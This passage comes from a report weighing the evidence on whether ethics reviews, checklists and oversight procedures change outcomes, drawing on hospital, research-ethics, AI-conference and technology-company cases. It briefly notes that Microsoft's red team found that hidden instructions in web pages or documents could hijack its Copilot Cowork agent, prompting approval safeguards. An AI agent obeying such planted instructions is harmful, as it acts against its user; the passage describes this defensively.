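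Such comparisons tend to overstate the checklist's benefit, because teams skip it when they are in a hurry, and they are often in a hurry because the patient is very ill. In one Dutch hospital that Urbach and colleagues cite, patients whose teams completed the checklist had 77% lower odds of dying than patients treated before the hospital introduced it. Those whose teams skipped it had 57% higher odds. Completing or skipping a form can't plausibly cause differences that large. Mayer and colleagues acknowledge that careful teams may also be more likely to complete checklists and to operate well.

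An AI company would have the same problem if it compared products that were assessed thoroughly with products that were assessed hastily. Many of the hastily assessed products would already have been in trouble, so the review would look more effective than it was.

### Checklists introduced with training

Hospitals that prepared their staff have reported better results than Ontario's. Gawande cites a US Department of Veterans Affairs programme that gave teams at 74 hospitals a day of training and cut deaths by 18% compared with other hospitals. In South Carolina, 14 hospitals completed a voluntary programme of twelve steps, which included persuading staff of the checklist's value. According to Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World*, the 30-day death rate at those hospitals fell from 3.38% to 2.84% between 2010 and 2013, while the rate at hospitals outside the programme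 rose from 3.50% to 3.71%.

The South Carolina study had a comparison group, unlike the eight-hospital and Ontario studies, but hospitals that volunteer for a long safety programme and finish it are probably improving in other ways as well. Ontario did not require team training, but 97 of its 101 hospitals told Urbach and colleagues that they had used some special programme to introduce the checklist, so it is too simple to say that Ontario had no training. Those programmes may have involved very little, since a yes-or-no question about training can't distinguish an afternoon of rehearsal from an email.

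Random assignment would deal with the problem of volunteers, but few researchers have used it. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a 2016 review of 25 studies, describes two randomised trials. In an Indian trial with 700 patients, deaths fell but the overall complication rate did not. In Norway, researchers introduced the checklist to five surgical specialties in random order, much like the staggered introduction suggested earlier for an AI company's divisions. Complications fell significantly, but the researchers excluded the quarter of operations in which teams were supposed to use the checklist and didn't, which brings back the bias that random assignment should have removed.

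The most recent appraisal of the pooled evidence on patients, *Safety of surgery* (González Mariño, 2024), examined three meta-analyses, all of which associated the checklist with fewer deaths and complications. In the latest, the risk of death with the checklist was 0.77 times the risk without it (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 0.89). González Mariño rated confidence in all three as "critically low", mainly because of how they combined studies and because they didn't properly assess publication bias. Most of the underlying studies were also observational.

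This evidence fits a modest benefit better than either a halving of deaths or no effect. For example, the 18% fall in the veterans' hospitals is compatible with Ontario's results. Researchers know much less about what makes a checklist useful, because they have mostly recorded whether teams completed it. Of the 300 studies in *Effect of the surgical safety checklist on provider and patient outcomes* (2022), only 38% gave any description of how teams completed the checklist.

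### Catheter infections in Michigan

A programme in Michigan's intensive care units achieved larger improvements with a shorter checklist. Doctors often insert a catheter into a large vein to give drugs, and bacteria can enter the blood along the catheter. Peter Pronovost, an intensive care doctor, had already tried a checklist of precautions for inserting catheters at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore, where managers authorised nurses to stop any doctor who skipped a step.

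The Michigan programme, in 108 units, also required staff to stop a doctor who was not following the precautions, except in an emergency. According to The Incidental Economist, staff were also taught how to prevent infections, each unit had a cart with the necessary supplies, doctors discussed every day whether each patient still needed the catheter, and teams regularly received their own infection figures. The average infection rate fell from 7.7 per 1,000 days of catheter use to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months. In the median unit, it fell from 2.7 to zero within three months.

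The most interesting feature for an AI company is that a junior colleague could stop the procedure. A doctor who had forgotten to wash his hands had to do so before going on, whereas with only a form to tick, he could have continued. But the programme introduced everything at once, so nobody can tell how much the power to stop contributed. The supply cart may have contributed as much, since people are more likely to use a sterile drape if it is within reach.

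The programme also lacked a comparison group, and infections were falling in many places at the time. When England copied the programme, infections there fell by more than half. But *"Matching Michigan"* (Bion, Richardson and colleagues, 2013) concluded that the fall was probably part of a wider improvement that had already begun. The Michigan results are therefore weaker evidence that a power to stop works than they first appear, although they are consistent with it.

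### Research ethics committees

A research ethics committee, which Americans call an institutional review board, must approve most studies of human subjects before they begin. Committees can require changes or refuse approval, a power many company reviewers lack. They have existed for decades, so one might expect good evidence on whether they protect people.

Little research has tested whether institutional review boards (IRBs) protect research participants. *A Systematic Review of the Empirical Literature Evaluating IRBs* (Abbott and Grady, 2011) found 43 studies of American boards. These showed that boards interpret the same regulations differently, take very different amounts of time, and sometimes reach different decisions about the same multi-site study. None evaluated whether the boards were effective. Because approval is compulsory, researchers cannot compare injuries in reviewed studies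 with injuries in similar unreviewed ones.

Committees change what researchers do, since a study that fails to get approval doesn't go ahead, but we lack evidence on whether these changes make participants safer, and by how much. The inconsistency between committees should concern companies that plan to give reviewers a veto. If two reviewers would make different decisions about the same hiring software, a product manager may reasonably see a refusal as bad luck and try to get the other reviewer next time. A company can easily test for inconsistency by sending the same file to two reviewers who don't know about each other.

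### Ethics consultations in intensive care

Hospital ethics consultants, by contrast, usually only advise. Doctors or families call them in over disagreements about treatment, such as whether to keep a dying patient on a ventilator. The consultant talks to everyone involved, clarifies what they disagree about, and suggests a way forward, but the doctors and the patient or family still decide.

*Effect of Ethics Consultations on Nonbeneficial Life-Sustaining Treatments in the Intensive Care Setting* (Schneiderman, Gilmer and colleagues, 2003) reports a randomised trial of 551 intensive care patients at seven US hospitals whose treatment had led to a conflict over values. The researchers offered an ethics consultation to a random half. Overall, the two groups were equally likely to die. Among the patients who died in hospital, those in the consultation group spent about three fewer days there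 and 1.7 fewer days on a ventilator. Of the staff, patients and relatives whom the researchers asked, 87% found the consultations helpful.

This is the best evidence in the section that an ethics procedure without a veto can change decisions, because it comes from random assignment and measures what people did rather than what they said. However, the main finding covers only patients who died, and nobody knew at the time of the consultation which patients would die. Whether fewer days of treatment were an improvement is also partly a moral judgement, although the similar death rates suggest that the consultations did not shorten the lives of people who would have recovered.

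The consultants had advantages that an AI reviewer may not have. They arrived when people already knew they had an ethical problem and had to decide soon. They also spoke directly to the decision-makers about one patient. An adviser who reads a form weeks before anyone has noticed a conflict is in a much weaker position.

### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Research ethics committees protect the people who take part in a study. Under US regulations, they should not consider the long-range effects of applying a study's findings, so a committee could approve a project on predicting crime without considering who might later be arrested. Stanford University set up its Ethics and Society Review to fill this gap, starting with a large AI research grant programme.

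Applicants write a short statement describing the risks their project poses to society and what they will do about them. A panel of academics from several fields reads it and either accepts it or asks for changes. The university does not release the grant until the applicants have completed this process, so the review takes place at the start of a project, before the researchers have collected any data.

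In *Ethics and Society Review*, Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021) evaluated the first year of a review they had helped create. The panel considered 41 proposals, sent about three in ten of the smaller ones back for at least one more round of discussion, and eventually supported all 41. It most often raised harms to minority groups, a lack of diverse voices in the research plan, possible misuse, and unrepresentative data. Of the researchers surveyed afterwards, 58% thought the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again.

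The survey was small, so the 95% confidence interval for the 58% runs from 37% to 77%. Respondents were also judging a process that controlled their funding, which might have led them to overstate its influence. Bernstein and colleagues did not compare the projects with similar ones that had skipped the review, or check later whether researchers had kept their promises. So many academics accepting a compulsory review without resentment is encouraging, but it is much less certain that the review changed their research.

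### Ethics flags at an AI conference

AI researchers publish much of their work at large annual conferences, where anonymous reviewers score each paper. Since 2020, these conferences have added ethics procedures, including statements of a paper's broader impact, checklists, and a box reviewers can tick to flag an ethical concern. They rarely reject a paper outright on ethical grounds. In 2021, NeurIPS, one of the largest, rejected one paper on those grounds and accepted several others on condition that their authors dealt with ethical problems.

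In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to ethics-flagged papers after rejection. They used the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), the only one of the three leading conferences that publishes every submission and its reviews. Of 47,893 submissions, 2,498 had an ethics flag, and 1,857 of those had been rejected or withdrawn. They searched for later public versions of these papers, read each likely match by hand, and kept 446.

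For each paper, Nishi and colleagues found the reviewer's concern and compared the relevant parts of the two versions. Changes to methods covered data, models, evaluations and experimental design. Changes to procedures covered matters such as consent, oversight and who could access the results. They classed a change as mainly rhetorical if authors had only added a discussion of harms or toned down a claim.

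| Change after the flag | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No observable change | 217 | 48.7% |
| Mainly rhetorical | 153 | 34.3% |
| Both procedures and methods | 57 | 12.8% |
| Mainly procedures | 14 | 3.1% |
| Mainly methods | 5 | 1.1% |

On the five-step scale from the start of the report, 83% of the papers got no further than a change of wording. In the other 76, authors took steps such as removing information that identified people, adding a safety test, or obtaining approval from an ethics committee.

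Nishi and colleagues read the full review history of 25 papers. ICLR authors can reply to their reviewers before the decision, and reviewers can raise their scores in response. Authors often answered the ethical criticism at length and made partial concessions, but left those concessions out of the next version. Suppose a team has trained a face recognition system on photographs of people who never gave permission. A reviewer objects, and the team offers to delete the photographs, but the conference rejects the paper anyway. The team no longer has to satisfy that reviewer, and the next conference will assign new reviewers who don't know about the offer. The team might then add a paragraph about consent and resubmit the paper without deleting the photographs.

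Ethical objections were also easy to discount, because usually only one of a paper's three to five reviewers raised them. In one case, the reviewer who flagged the paper gave it a higher score than the other reviewers did. An author who wants to be accepted next time will naturally focus on the technical complaints that lowered the score.

Three authors agreed to interviews, and all three treated reviews mainly as a guide to getting published. One thought reviews were "mostly to filter out papers", and another compared them to a coin flip. The third called peer review "really about an editorial process", although that author's team had recruited 5,000 people to relabel its data.

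The 83% figure may not capture the full effect of the reviews because, as Nishi and colleagues point out, they could not count projects that authors abandoned in response to a flag. This is the problem of anticipation again, except that the authors give up after the review instead of before it. The sample also leaves out the 641 flagged papers that were neither rejected nor withdrawn, whose authors may have kept their promises because acceptance depended on them. Some flags were probably mistaken or unnecessary. In six of the 25 papers that the team read closely, the authors already had a relevant practice in place, so it would be unfair to blame them for not changing it.

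Other limits make the reviews look more effective than they were. The study had no comparison group of similar papers that nobody flagged, so it is impossible to tell how many of the 76 teams would have made the same changes anyway. Researchers often add tests and clean their data between submissions. Nishi and colleagues also do not report how often authors dropped a concession, or how often the four people who classified the papers agreed. The broad result is still hard to dismiss. Even if a third of the 370 unchanged or reworded papers needed no change and are excluded, more than three-quarters of the remaining flagged papers kept the methods and procedures that the reviewer objected to.

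Nishi and colleagues recommend that authors confidentially disclose earlier ethics flags when they resubmit, so that an independent ethics reviewer can check whether the problem remains. They also propose an ethics review before researchers collect data, which is roughly what Stanford does.

### Lessons for product releases

The surgical results apply least well to the open-ended questions on an impact assessment. Several items on the surgical checklist prompt a specific action that earlier research had shown to work, such as giving antibiotics shortly before the incision. A question like "Could this product harm vulnerable people?" prompts no such action, and a team can answer it sincerely without making anybody safer. The closest equivalents in AI are narrow technical checks, such as measuring how often hiring software fails to select qualified applicants in each age group. AI fairness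 checklists include some checks of this kind, which are likely to help more than the general questions.

Surgeons and product teams also have different motives. A surgeon gains nothing from an infected wound, and most of the checklist steps take seconds, whereas a product team may have to give up revenue or miss a launch date to fix what a review finds. The conference study is therefore probably a better guide than the hospital studies to how a product team will respond to an advisory reviewer, because authors, like product teams, want to get their work out and find it easier to rewrite the text than to redo the work.

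Most companies also can't measure harm the way Ontario did. Suppose that 5% of launches lead to a serious incident and that a review reduces this to 4%, a larger relative benefit than Ontario's best estimate. A company would need about 6,700 launches with the review and 6,700 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It can avoid this problem by counting errors within a product instead of incidents across products. Software that ranks a million applicants makes enough mistakes for a company to see whether a safeguard reduced them, if someone finds out which rejected applicants were qualified.

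The lesson about paper compliance transfers most directly to AI companies, because it depends on how people treat compulsory forms and hardly at all on surgery. A company can check whether its reviews are real by having someone independent sit in on a random sample and compare what they see with what the forms record. The conference lost track of earlier objections, which a company can avoid more easily because a shelved product usually comes back to the same company. Those objections, and any promises made in response, need to stay with the product even if its name and manager change.

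## Interviews with people who do ethics work in technology companies

An audit can show that staff skipped a checklist or dropped a promise, but finding out why usually takes an interview. Interviews also supply most of the evidence in the August 2026 review by Deng and colleagues, in which only two of the 161 studies used controlled experiments. According to the review, ethics work is much better organised than in 2019, but launches still tend to take priority when the two conflict.

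In studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers had not considered fairness relevant to their work, and those who tested for it often did so only after a public complaint. Since 2023, researchers have described companies with regular testing procedures, staff whose performance targets include good documentation, and teams that look for bias in training data while they are still defining the problem. Most of this evidence compares different people at different companies. Vaast (2025) provides stronger evidence because it interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. These practitioners thought that people had started to take AI ethics more seriously.

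The time, money and priority given to ethics work have improved much less. More than 120 of the 161 papers mention that companies put this work behind other AI development. Ethics teams are short of staff and must work to product teams' timetables, and leaders often resist fixes that would cost money or delay a launch. In studies from 2024 and 2025, practitioners said they had time for only superficial bias tests. Papers report a lack of expertise about as often. In one study, many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding them, then used the ones they picked to argue that their model was fair.

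The figure of 120 is a count of papers, and a paper could be counted because a few of its interviewees raised the problem, so it does not mean that three-quarters of companies neglect ethics work. Deng and colleagues also have a stake in the subject. Five of the nine work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had published studies that met the review's criteria. Microsoft benefits from evidence that company ethics programmes are maturing, so the findings of progress warrant slightly more caution than the criticisms.

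### Control over measurement but not over remedies

Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, asked whether better-organised ethics work changes products. In 2023 they interviewed 26 people in the US, most of them engineers or product managers, who did ethics work at eight technology companies. The interviewees could explain in detail how they found and measured problems, but many admitted that they knew little about what the product teams had then decided.

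Ethics staff had much more control over measuring problems than over fixing them, because measurement doesn't interfere with anyone's work. An engineer can calculate how often hiring software overlooks older applicants without asking the product team to give anything up. To fix the problem, the team might have to collect new data and launch three months late. The product team makes that decision, and its targets usually favor launching on time.

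One applied scientist described a dispute over a generative AI product. The ethics team wanted to restrict certain sensitive inputs and outputs because people might misuse them. The product team refused because it saw the unrestricted function as an exciting feature to sell. After some negotiation, the product team kept the function but followed the ethics team's more cautious advice on other parts of the system. A company could fairly list this as a case in which its ethics team added safeguards, even though the function the ethics team objected to remained.

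The same scientist recalled what the ethics team was told three months before a major launch: "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best." The company already had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures. Ahlawat and colleagues number their interviewees, which shows that several of the study's most striking examples come from this one person, including the estimate that product teams choose quick fixes nine times out of ten when ethics staff are not involved. These examples are evidence of one person's experience and should not count as separate cases.

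Other interviewees gave similar accounts. One said a company introduced a list of blocked words before publicly demonstrating its main new products, and that the list then broke other systems. Another agreed with the applied scientist that companies had released generative AI products with faults that staff already knew about but had not made a priority to fix, and that some of these faults later made the news.

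Not all ethics staff want more power. The applied scientist thought product managers were the right people to decide, because they also have to consider whether a model is useful and affordable. This is reasonable, since a reviewer responsible only for preventing harm may reject too much. But a product manager responsible mainly for launches is biased towards approval. Some interviewees said it helped when an executive who shared their aims joined the negotiation.

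### Persuading one team at a time

Ethics staff who lack the authority to make decisions have to persuade their colleagues. One person Ali and colleagues interviewed rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams, and offered instead to help them make a better product. Another found out who had the most influence on a team so that he could have the right people in the room when he presented his results. Reorganisations were frequent (one intern's team had three bosses in three months) and could undo this work by separating ethics staff from the colleagues they had won over.

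Ethics staff put more effort into teams that welcomed them, and sometimes gave up on teams that were indifferent or annoyed. Ahlawat and colleagues also found that the most cooperative teams often had a personal interest in ethics. The products that get the most scrutiny may therefore be those whose developers would have been careful anyway. As with the surgical checklists, this would make ethics work look more effective than it is.

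Teams that ethics staff never reach are harder to study. Ali and colleagues interviewed a director at a large company who had never consulted its fairness team and said that ethical problems rarely surfaced there. Academics had repeatedly criticised the company for racial bias in its algorithms. The researchers also contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. Even if the six had been a random sample, the true share of product managers who had heard of such a team could be anywhere from under 1% to 64%, so the result is mainly a reason to survey more of them.

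In late 2019, ethics work depended even more on individuals. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*. Eleven did ethics work as volunteers on top of their official jobs, and 14 worked alone. Some volunteers had trouble explaining the work in their performance reviews. Most interviewees also said they lacked measures of its effect, which made it hard to ask for credit or resources.

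Most of these organisations acted only under outside pressure, and staff learned to use that pressure. Some asked in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out about a problem. One person sent screenshots of bad results to influential colleagues. In several cases, volunteers investigated possible bias in a model nearing release, and the company set up a full-time team only because of what they found. Review processes that spread the work across several teams helped, as did oversight from lawyers.

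Rakova and colleagues also held a workshop at a machine learning conference, where 13 small groups discussed how an imaginary AI company could improve. One resulting recommendation was to give people at several levels of an organisation the ability to veto. The participants had chosen to attend a session on responsible AI, so the recommendation reflects what advocates want and is not evidence that vetoes work.

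### Arguments that move product teams

Arguments about product quality work when the ethical choice is also good for business. A language model that invents facts or insults people is a worse product, and a product manager doesn't need to care about ethics to see that. These arguments are much weaker when a problem affects few users. One engineer in Ahlawat and colleagues' study wanted to improve local civic content on a social media platform, but the product team resisted because this content was too small a share of the total to affect its main targets. A team could easily resist fixing a flaw in hiring software for the same reason if it affected only 1% of applicants, even if it harmed them badly.

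Ethics staff had more power during a crisis, such as a public scandal or a tense election. Companies then let them change models quickly, and some of those changes led to lasting projects. But a company that relies on crises to prompt such changes gives its ethics staff the most control after the harm has happened.

Legal requirements influenced product teams most. One interviewee said that a single lawyer calling something a legal requirement would "override any amount of executive disgruntlement and disagreement". The law turns a speculative harm into a definite cost, and the company knows that a regulator may ask about it. Another interviewee said there was "virtually no way" to get fairness work started when there was no legal risk and the work would seriously hurt the product.

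This account of lawyers' power comes from people who had asked lawyers for help, because Ahlawat and colleagues did not set out to interview legal or policy staff. Lawyers might remember more occasions when executives overruled them. Still, the finding fits what Deng and colleagues report, which is that companies have hired staff and written policies because they expected regulation, before anyone could enforce it.

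Relying on the law also narrows the work. Some of Ahlawat and colleagues' interviewees complained that their teams spent so much time on compliance that they had little left for other problems, such as explaining a system's decisions to its users. Companies can also satisfy a vague law by adding procedures without changing what they do. Deng and colleagues cite Edelman's research on American employers, many of whom responded to anti-discrimination laws by setting up formal procedures. Courts came to accept these procedures as evidence of good conduct even where the employers' practices had not changed. Deng and colleagues suspect that something similar is already happening with AI, and recommend that regulators ask companies to show how they acted on the risks they identified.

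### Release procedures and built-in metrics

The most encouraging evidence in Ahlawat and colleagues' study is about formal release procedures. At the companies with the most developed programmes, a product had to pass several checkpoints, each reviewed and approved by named people. This was especially common for products that legal or policy staff had classed as high-risk. Product teams knew the review was coming, so they had to think about possible harms in advance. Senior leaders sometimes read the documents closely and asked whether a team had picked only its most flattering data.

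These procedures usually started as voluntary. Ethics staff asked teams one by one to take part, and the company later made the review compulsory with support from leadership. The voluntary period gave staff time to fix a clumsy process before anyone had to use it. Teams could still negotiate a lot under a compulsory review, because reviewers required essential changes before launch but let teams put off slower ones until a later release. Promises to fix something later are easy to forget, as the study of flagged conference papers showed.

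Only a small minority of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed described formal reviews. At their companies, teams completed an impact assessment early in development, and a committee had to approve any product that counted as a sensitive use. The people who described this process mostly liked it. Other interviewees said product teams often came to them only after training a model, when a major change would delay the launch.

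Ethics staff also made progress by building their measurements into tools that engineers already used. Technology companies constantly run A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on different groups of users. At some companies, ethics teams added fairness or toxicity measures to the testing system, so engineers automatically saw them next to the usual business figures. A small ethics team could then reach far more products than it could have covered in person. But one interviewee said that getting such a measure included did not guarantee that people would act on it.

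### What practitioners expected from a fairness checklist

In *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (2020), Madaio, Stark and colleagues asked practitioners to help design a fairness checklist before anyone had to follow it. Three of the four researchers worked at Microsoft Research. The study involved 48 people from 12 technology companies, with 14 interviews followed by 27 workshops. Participants put notes next to draft items they wanted to change, and coloured dots next to those they thought would be especially easy or difficult. In the second round, they also responded to storyboards that showed the checklist working well or badly in an imaginary team.

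The participants mainly hoped that a checklist would make it easier to object. One said that without a checkpoint where someone was supposed to speak up, the only option was to be an "annoying squeaky wheel". Another wanted everyone to have a "big red button" they could press without their colleagues seeing them as troublemakers. If a checklist includes a question about whether hiring software treats older applicants fairly, an engineer who answers no is only doing her job. The experiment on the ACM code did not test for this benefit.

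Participants also feared that teams would do the minimum and then treat fairness as settled. One warned that teams could easily game any item with a numerical target. Madaio and colleagues therefore left out numerical thresholds and wrote instructions for teams to "scrutinize" their plans or define their own criteria for fairness.

Ali and colleagues' interviewees said that engineers introduced to fairness toolkits wanted to know what score they had to reach, such as 80% or 85%, and that there was often no clear answer. A checklist without a set score is harder to game but also harder to enforce, and a team that chooses its own criterion can choose one it already meets. A sensible compromise is to let the team propose a threshold but require a reviewer to approve it before anyone sees the test results.

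Some checklist items were difficult however they were worded. Most participants thought they should consult the people a system might affect, but lacked the time, money or methods to do it. Teams that monitored a product's speed and revenue after launch usually had no way to monitor its fairness. Participants also expected a checklist to work only if leaders supported it. One recalled the "magic" effect of a chief technology officer telling staff to think about ethics.

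Madaio, Stark and colleagues warn in the published version of *AI Fairness Checklist* that a team may miss harms if it considers each group separately. Hiring software could treat women and older people acceptably on average and still reject too many older women. This warning is specific enough for an engineer to act on right away. But general-purpose checklists often aren't this relevant to a particular product, so Madaio, Chen and colleagues later studied how practitioners adapt the checklist to their own work in *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*.

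The 2020 study recorded what practitioners expected and did not test whether their products became fairer. People who volunteer for a fairness workshop are probably more willing than their colleagues to use a fairness checklist. The people Ali and colleagues interviewed, who had tried to influence product teams, had mixed feelings about checklists. They thought a checklist might not change a product by itself but could alert an expert, who would then talk to the team.

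### Why interviews cannot give rates

Interviews are good evidence about mechanisms. One believable account is enough to show that a product manager can reject a fix because it would delay a launch. But even many such accounts would not show whether this happens in 5% of disputes or 95%.

The people interviewed are not a random sample. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many declined because of confidentiality agreements or advice from their company's lawyers. The people with the strictest agreements may be the ones who know about cancelled products, which would make reviews look weaker in interviews than they are. But people whose employers ignored them may also be the most afraid to talk, which would make reviews look stronger. Researchers also often found participants through earlier participants, who presumably recommended colleagues with similar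 views.

Ali and colleagues told participants that they were interested in barriers and challenges, which invites people to talk about failures. Ahlawat and colleagues drew on the earlier studies by Ali and Rakova when they planned their own, so the three sets of findings are not independent. The three studies' agreement on the importance of launch dates and product managers is still persuasive, because so many people described the same pressures in detail.

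Interviews with ethics staff would miss many decisions even if the sample were random. Ethics staff often don't learn what a product team finally did, and they can't count the ideas that a team dropped before contacting them. A product manager might also take their advice months later without telling them. Researchers would need to interview both sides of a dispute and check their accounts against the company's release records to find out what happened.

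This research is easy to misread as showing how often ethics work leads to change. Stanford HAI's *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies* (2023), a policy brief on Ali and colleagues' interviews, states that "relatively few" companies have made meaningful changes. That may be true, but 25 interviews cannot establish it. Ali and colleagues also cite a survey in which 80% of people who audit algorithms said they had made recommendations that were not implemented. The 80% is a share of auditors, not of recommendations, so it would include an auditor who had made fifty recommendations and seen only one go unimplemented.

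For *Understanding Ethical Practices in AI*, Baldwin, Ghanavati and Wörsdörfer (2025) surveyed 414 people in 43 countries, mostly about what they knew and did. Managers often said they led risk assessments, but the researchers did not check whether those assessments had changed a product. Findings can also depend on who takes part. Deng and colleagues found consistently higher awareness of responsible AI in studies of European practitioners, but in the survey by Baldwin and colleagues, Europeans were less familiar than North Americans with most ethical principles, with exceptions such as privacy and data protection.

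The interview findings may also apply poorly to frontier AI companies. Deng and colleagues' review covers studies up to August 2025, most of which do not focus on generative AI. Deng and colleagues call for research inside companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, where fast development and high stakes may create different problems. A company that releases a few very large models a year presumably involves its top executives in each release, whereas a social media company makes many small changes that its top executives never see.

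Companies could measure decoupling themselves. Ahlawat and colleagues suggest recording how often a company approves an update even though a bias measure in its A/B test crossed the threshold. If the hiring company's updates crossed the threshold 40 times in a year and it released 36 of them unchanged, the measure would have little influence. To estimate how much the measure changes decisions, the company could calculate it for every team from the start but show it to teams in stages, in random order. It could then compare how often teams released updates that crossed the threshold with and without seeing the figure. Someone would still have to watch the hidden figures and step in if one revealed a serious harm.

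## Product decisions that company ethics reviews changed or failed to change

Interviews with ethics staff seldom cover a decision through to its outcome. More is known about a few decisions, because a company described them or somebody leaked the details. In some cases, a review panel stopped or narrowed a product. In others, executives went ahead against the reviewers' advice, or reviewers approved something the company later withdrew.

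### Projects that Google, Microsoft and IBM stopped or narrowed

A September 2021 Reuters story, carried by Claims Journal (2021), described several decisions by ethics panels at Google, Microsoft and IBM. The details came from interviews with the companies' own AI ethics chiefs.

The most expensive refusal was probably Google's. In September 2020, its cloud business considered helping a financial firm use AI to decide whom to lend to. Google thought the market for AI credit scoring could grow to billions of dollars a year. But in October, an ethics committee of about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers voted unanimously against the project, because a system that learned from past lending might repeat past discrimination. The committee also ruled out all other deals related to creditworthiness until it was satisfied that such concerns were resolved.

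That general rule probably mattered more than the single refusal. The committee had already rejected three similar proposals in the previous year, including one from a credit card company. Once the rule existed, salespeople had no reason to bring a fifth. The committee may not have faced much resistance, however. Tracy Pizzo Frey, a committee member, said her counterpart in sales had also been eager for a broader ruling.

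Google also held back an expansion of its software for reading emotions. It already sold a tool that labelled photographs of people as showing joy, sorrow, anger or surprise, and it planned to add more emotions. A company-wide panel of senior executives and engineers decided that inferring emotions could be culturally insensitive, partly because people in different cultures associate facial expressions with different feelings. A committee in the cloud business then blocked 13 planned labels, including embarrassment and contentment. The original four stayed on sale while the committee reviewed them.

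Microsoft reviewed software that could reproduce a person's voice from a short sample. The software could restore speech to people who had lost it, but could also produce fake recordings of politicians. A review panel debated it for more than two years and consulted the company's president, Brad Smith. Microsoft fully released the software in February 2021, with conditions. The company has to verify that the person whose voice a customer copies has consented, and trained staff must approve each purchase. Microsoft may have spent some of those two years finishing the software, but the conditions clearly limited who could buy it and for what purpose.

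Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, a client asked IBM to adapt face recognition to spot fevers and face coverings. IBM's ethics board of about 20 department leaders declined because manual checks would do the job with less intrusion on privacy. IBM later stopped offering face recognition, so the project might not have lasted long even if the board had approved it.

The panels at all three companies had the authority to decide, or at least executives treated their conclusions as final. The main weakness of the evidence is that the ethics chiefs were describing their own successes. A sales manager might have said that the lending deal was already doubtful for legal or technical reasons.

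### Microsoft's Sensitive Uses reviews

According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), product and sales teams submitted more than 450 cases to the company's review programme for sensitive uses of AI between July 2025 and June 2026, about a quarter of the 1,900 or so submitted since 2019. More than 30% concerned AI agents or similar tools that act on a user's behalf, and nearly 30% were systems Microsoft was building for a particular customer. Microsoft also conducted nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features in the same year.

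These numbers show that the reviews are routine, but Microsoft's account of its release decisions sorts the sensitive cases by subject and not by outcome, so a reader cannot tell whether the company refused 2 or 200 of the 450. Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* reports that the company has said it declined to build and deploy specific AI applications. Its refusal to support face recognition at traffic stops is one of the few that outsiders know about.

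The two most detailed sensitive-use examples in the 2026 report ended in a release with safeguards. One was Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and arrange meetings. Before its release, the reviewers worked with Microsoft's red team, which attacks products to find their faults. They identified several risks, including hidden instructions in a web page or document that could take control of the agent. The product team then added protections. For example, Cowork needs the user's approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user gave permission at the start. It also refuses to evaluate individual employees' performance. Microsoft offered Cowork through an early-access programme in March 2026 and made it generally available in June.

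Microsoft's Copilot Health answers medical questions and can draw on a user's health records. The product team and Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI worried that people would leave out important details. Someone who asks about calf pain, for example, might not mention a recent long-haul flight, which can cause a dangerous blood clot. Microsoft therefore designed the product to ask follow-up questions. It opened the product to a limited group of American adults in May 2026.

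Microsoft doesn't say what either team had planned before the review, so it is hard to estimate how much the reviews changed. A team building an email agent would probably have added an approval step anyway, since customers don't want software that emails the wrong client. The refusal to evaluate employees is more likely to have resulted from the review, because some employers would pay for that feature.

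In a third example, testers of an image generator found that it sometimes drew children when users hadn't explicitly asked for them, as in a picture of people on a trampoline. The team made the filter stricter and accepted that it would also block some harmless pictures. This change came out of safety testing, and Microsoft does not present it as a sensitive-use case.

### Axon and face recognition

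Axon makes Tasers and is the main supplier of body cameras to American police. In 2018 it set up an outside ethics board, whose members included lawyers, technologists and former police chiefs. The board could advise Axon but not approve or block a product.

The Axon AI Ethics Board (2019), in its *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board*, concluded that face recognition was too unreliable for body cameras and worked less well on women, young people and people of colour. It advised Axon to commit to not developing face-matching products, whether for cameras or for its online storage of police evidence. Rick Smith, Axon's chief executive, accepted part of this advice, saying in a statement quoted by Complex that Axon would not sell face matching on its body cameras "at this time".

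This is probably the best-known case of an AI company taking an ethics board's advice, but Axon gave up less than it might seem. It had told the board that none of its staff were building face matching into a product, and its camera batteries could not have powered continuous scanning for an officer's whole shift. Dozens of civil rights groups had also written to the board in 2018 to demand that Axon never offer real-time face recognition on body cameras. Axon might have waited even without the board. The board's members thought early involvement was essential, because a company can change a design more easily before it has built anything.

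Axon held back on face recognition for six years. In December 2025, about 50 police officers in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras that used it to look for about 7,000 people on police watch lists, according to an Associated Press story carried by Sentinel Colorado. Officers did not learn of any matches during the test, and police analysed the results later. Smith called the project early-stage field research, not a product launch. He said the technology had become much more accurate, although Axon acknowledged that distance, lighting and camera angle could still reduce accuracy more for people with darker skin.

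In 2019 the board had said Axon should at least wait until the technology was much more accurate and performed equally well across groups. It had also asked for evidence of benefits and for public debate before any police force adopted the technology. By 2025 the board no longer existed, so it could not judge whether Axon had met these conditions. Barry Friedman, its former chair, said the test lacked transparency and that Axon should publish its evaluations.

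Alberta's privacy commissioner received the Edmonton police's impact assessment on the day they announced their facial recognition test. Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial* reports that she said they needed her approval before starting, and that the police disagreed. Her review was still under way in April 2026, according to Taproot Edmonton's *Headlines* (2026). The assessment arrived too late to influence the decision to launch, but it might still affect whether the police expand the project.

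### Axon's Taser drone

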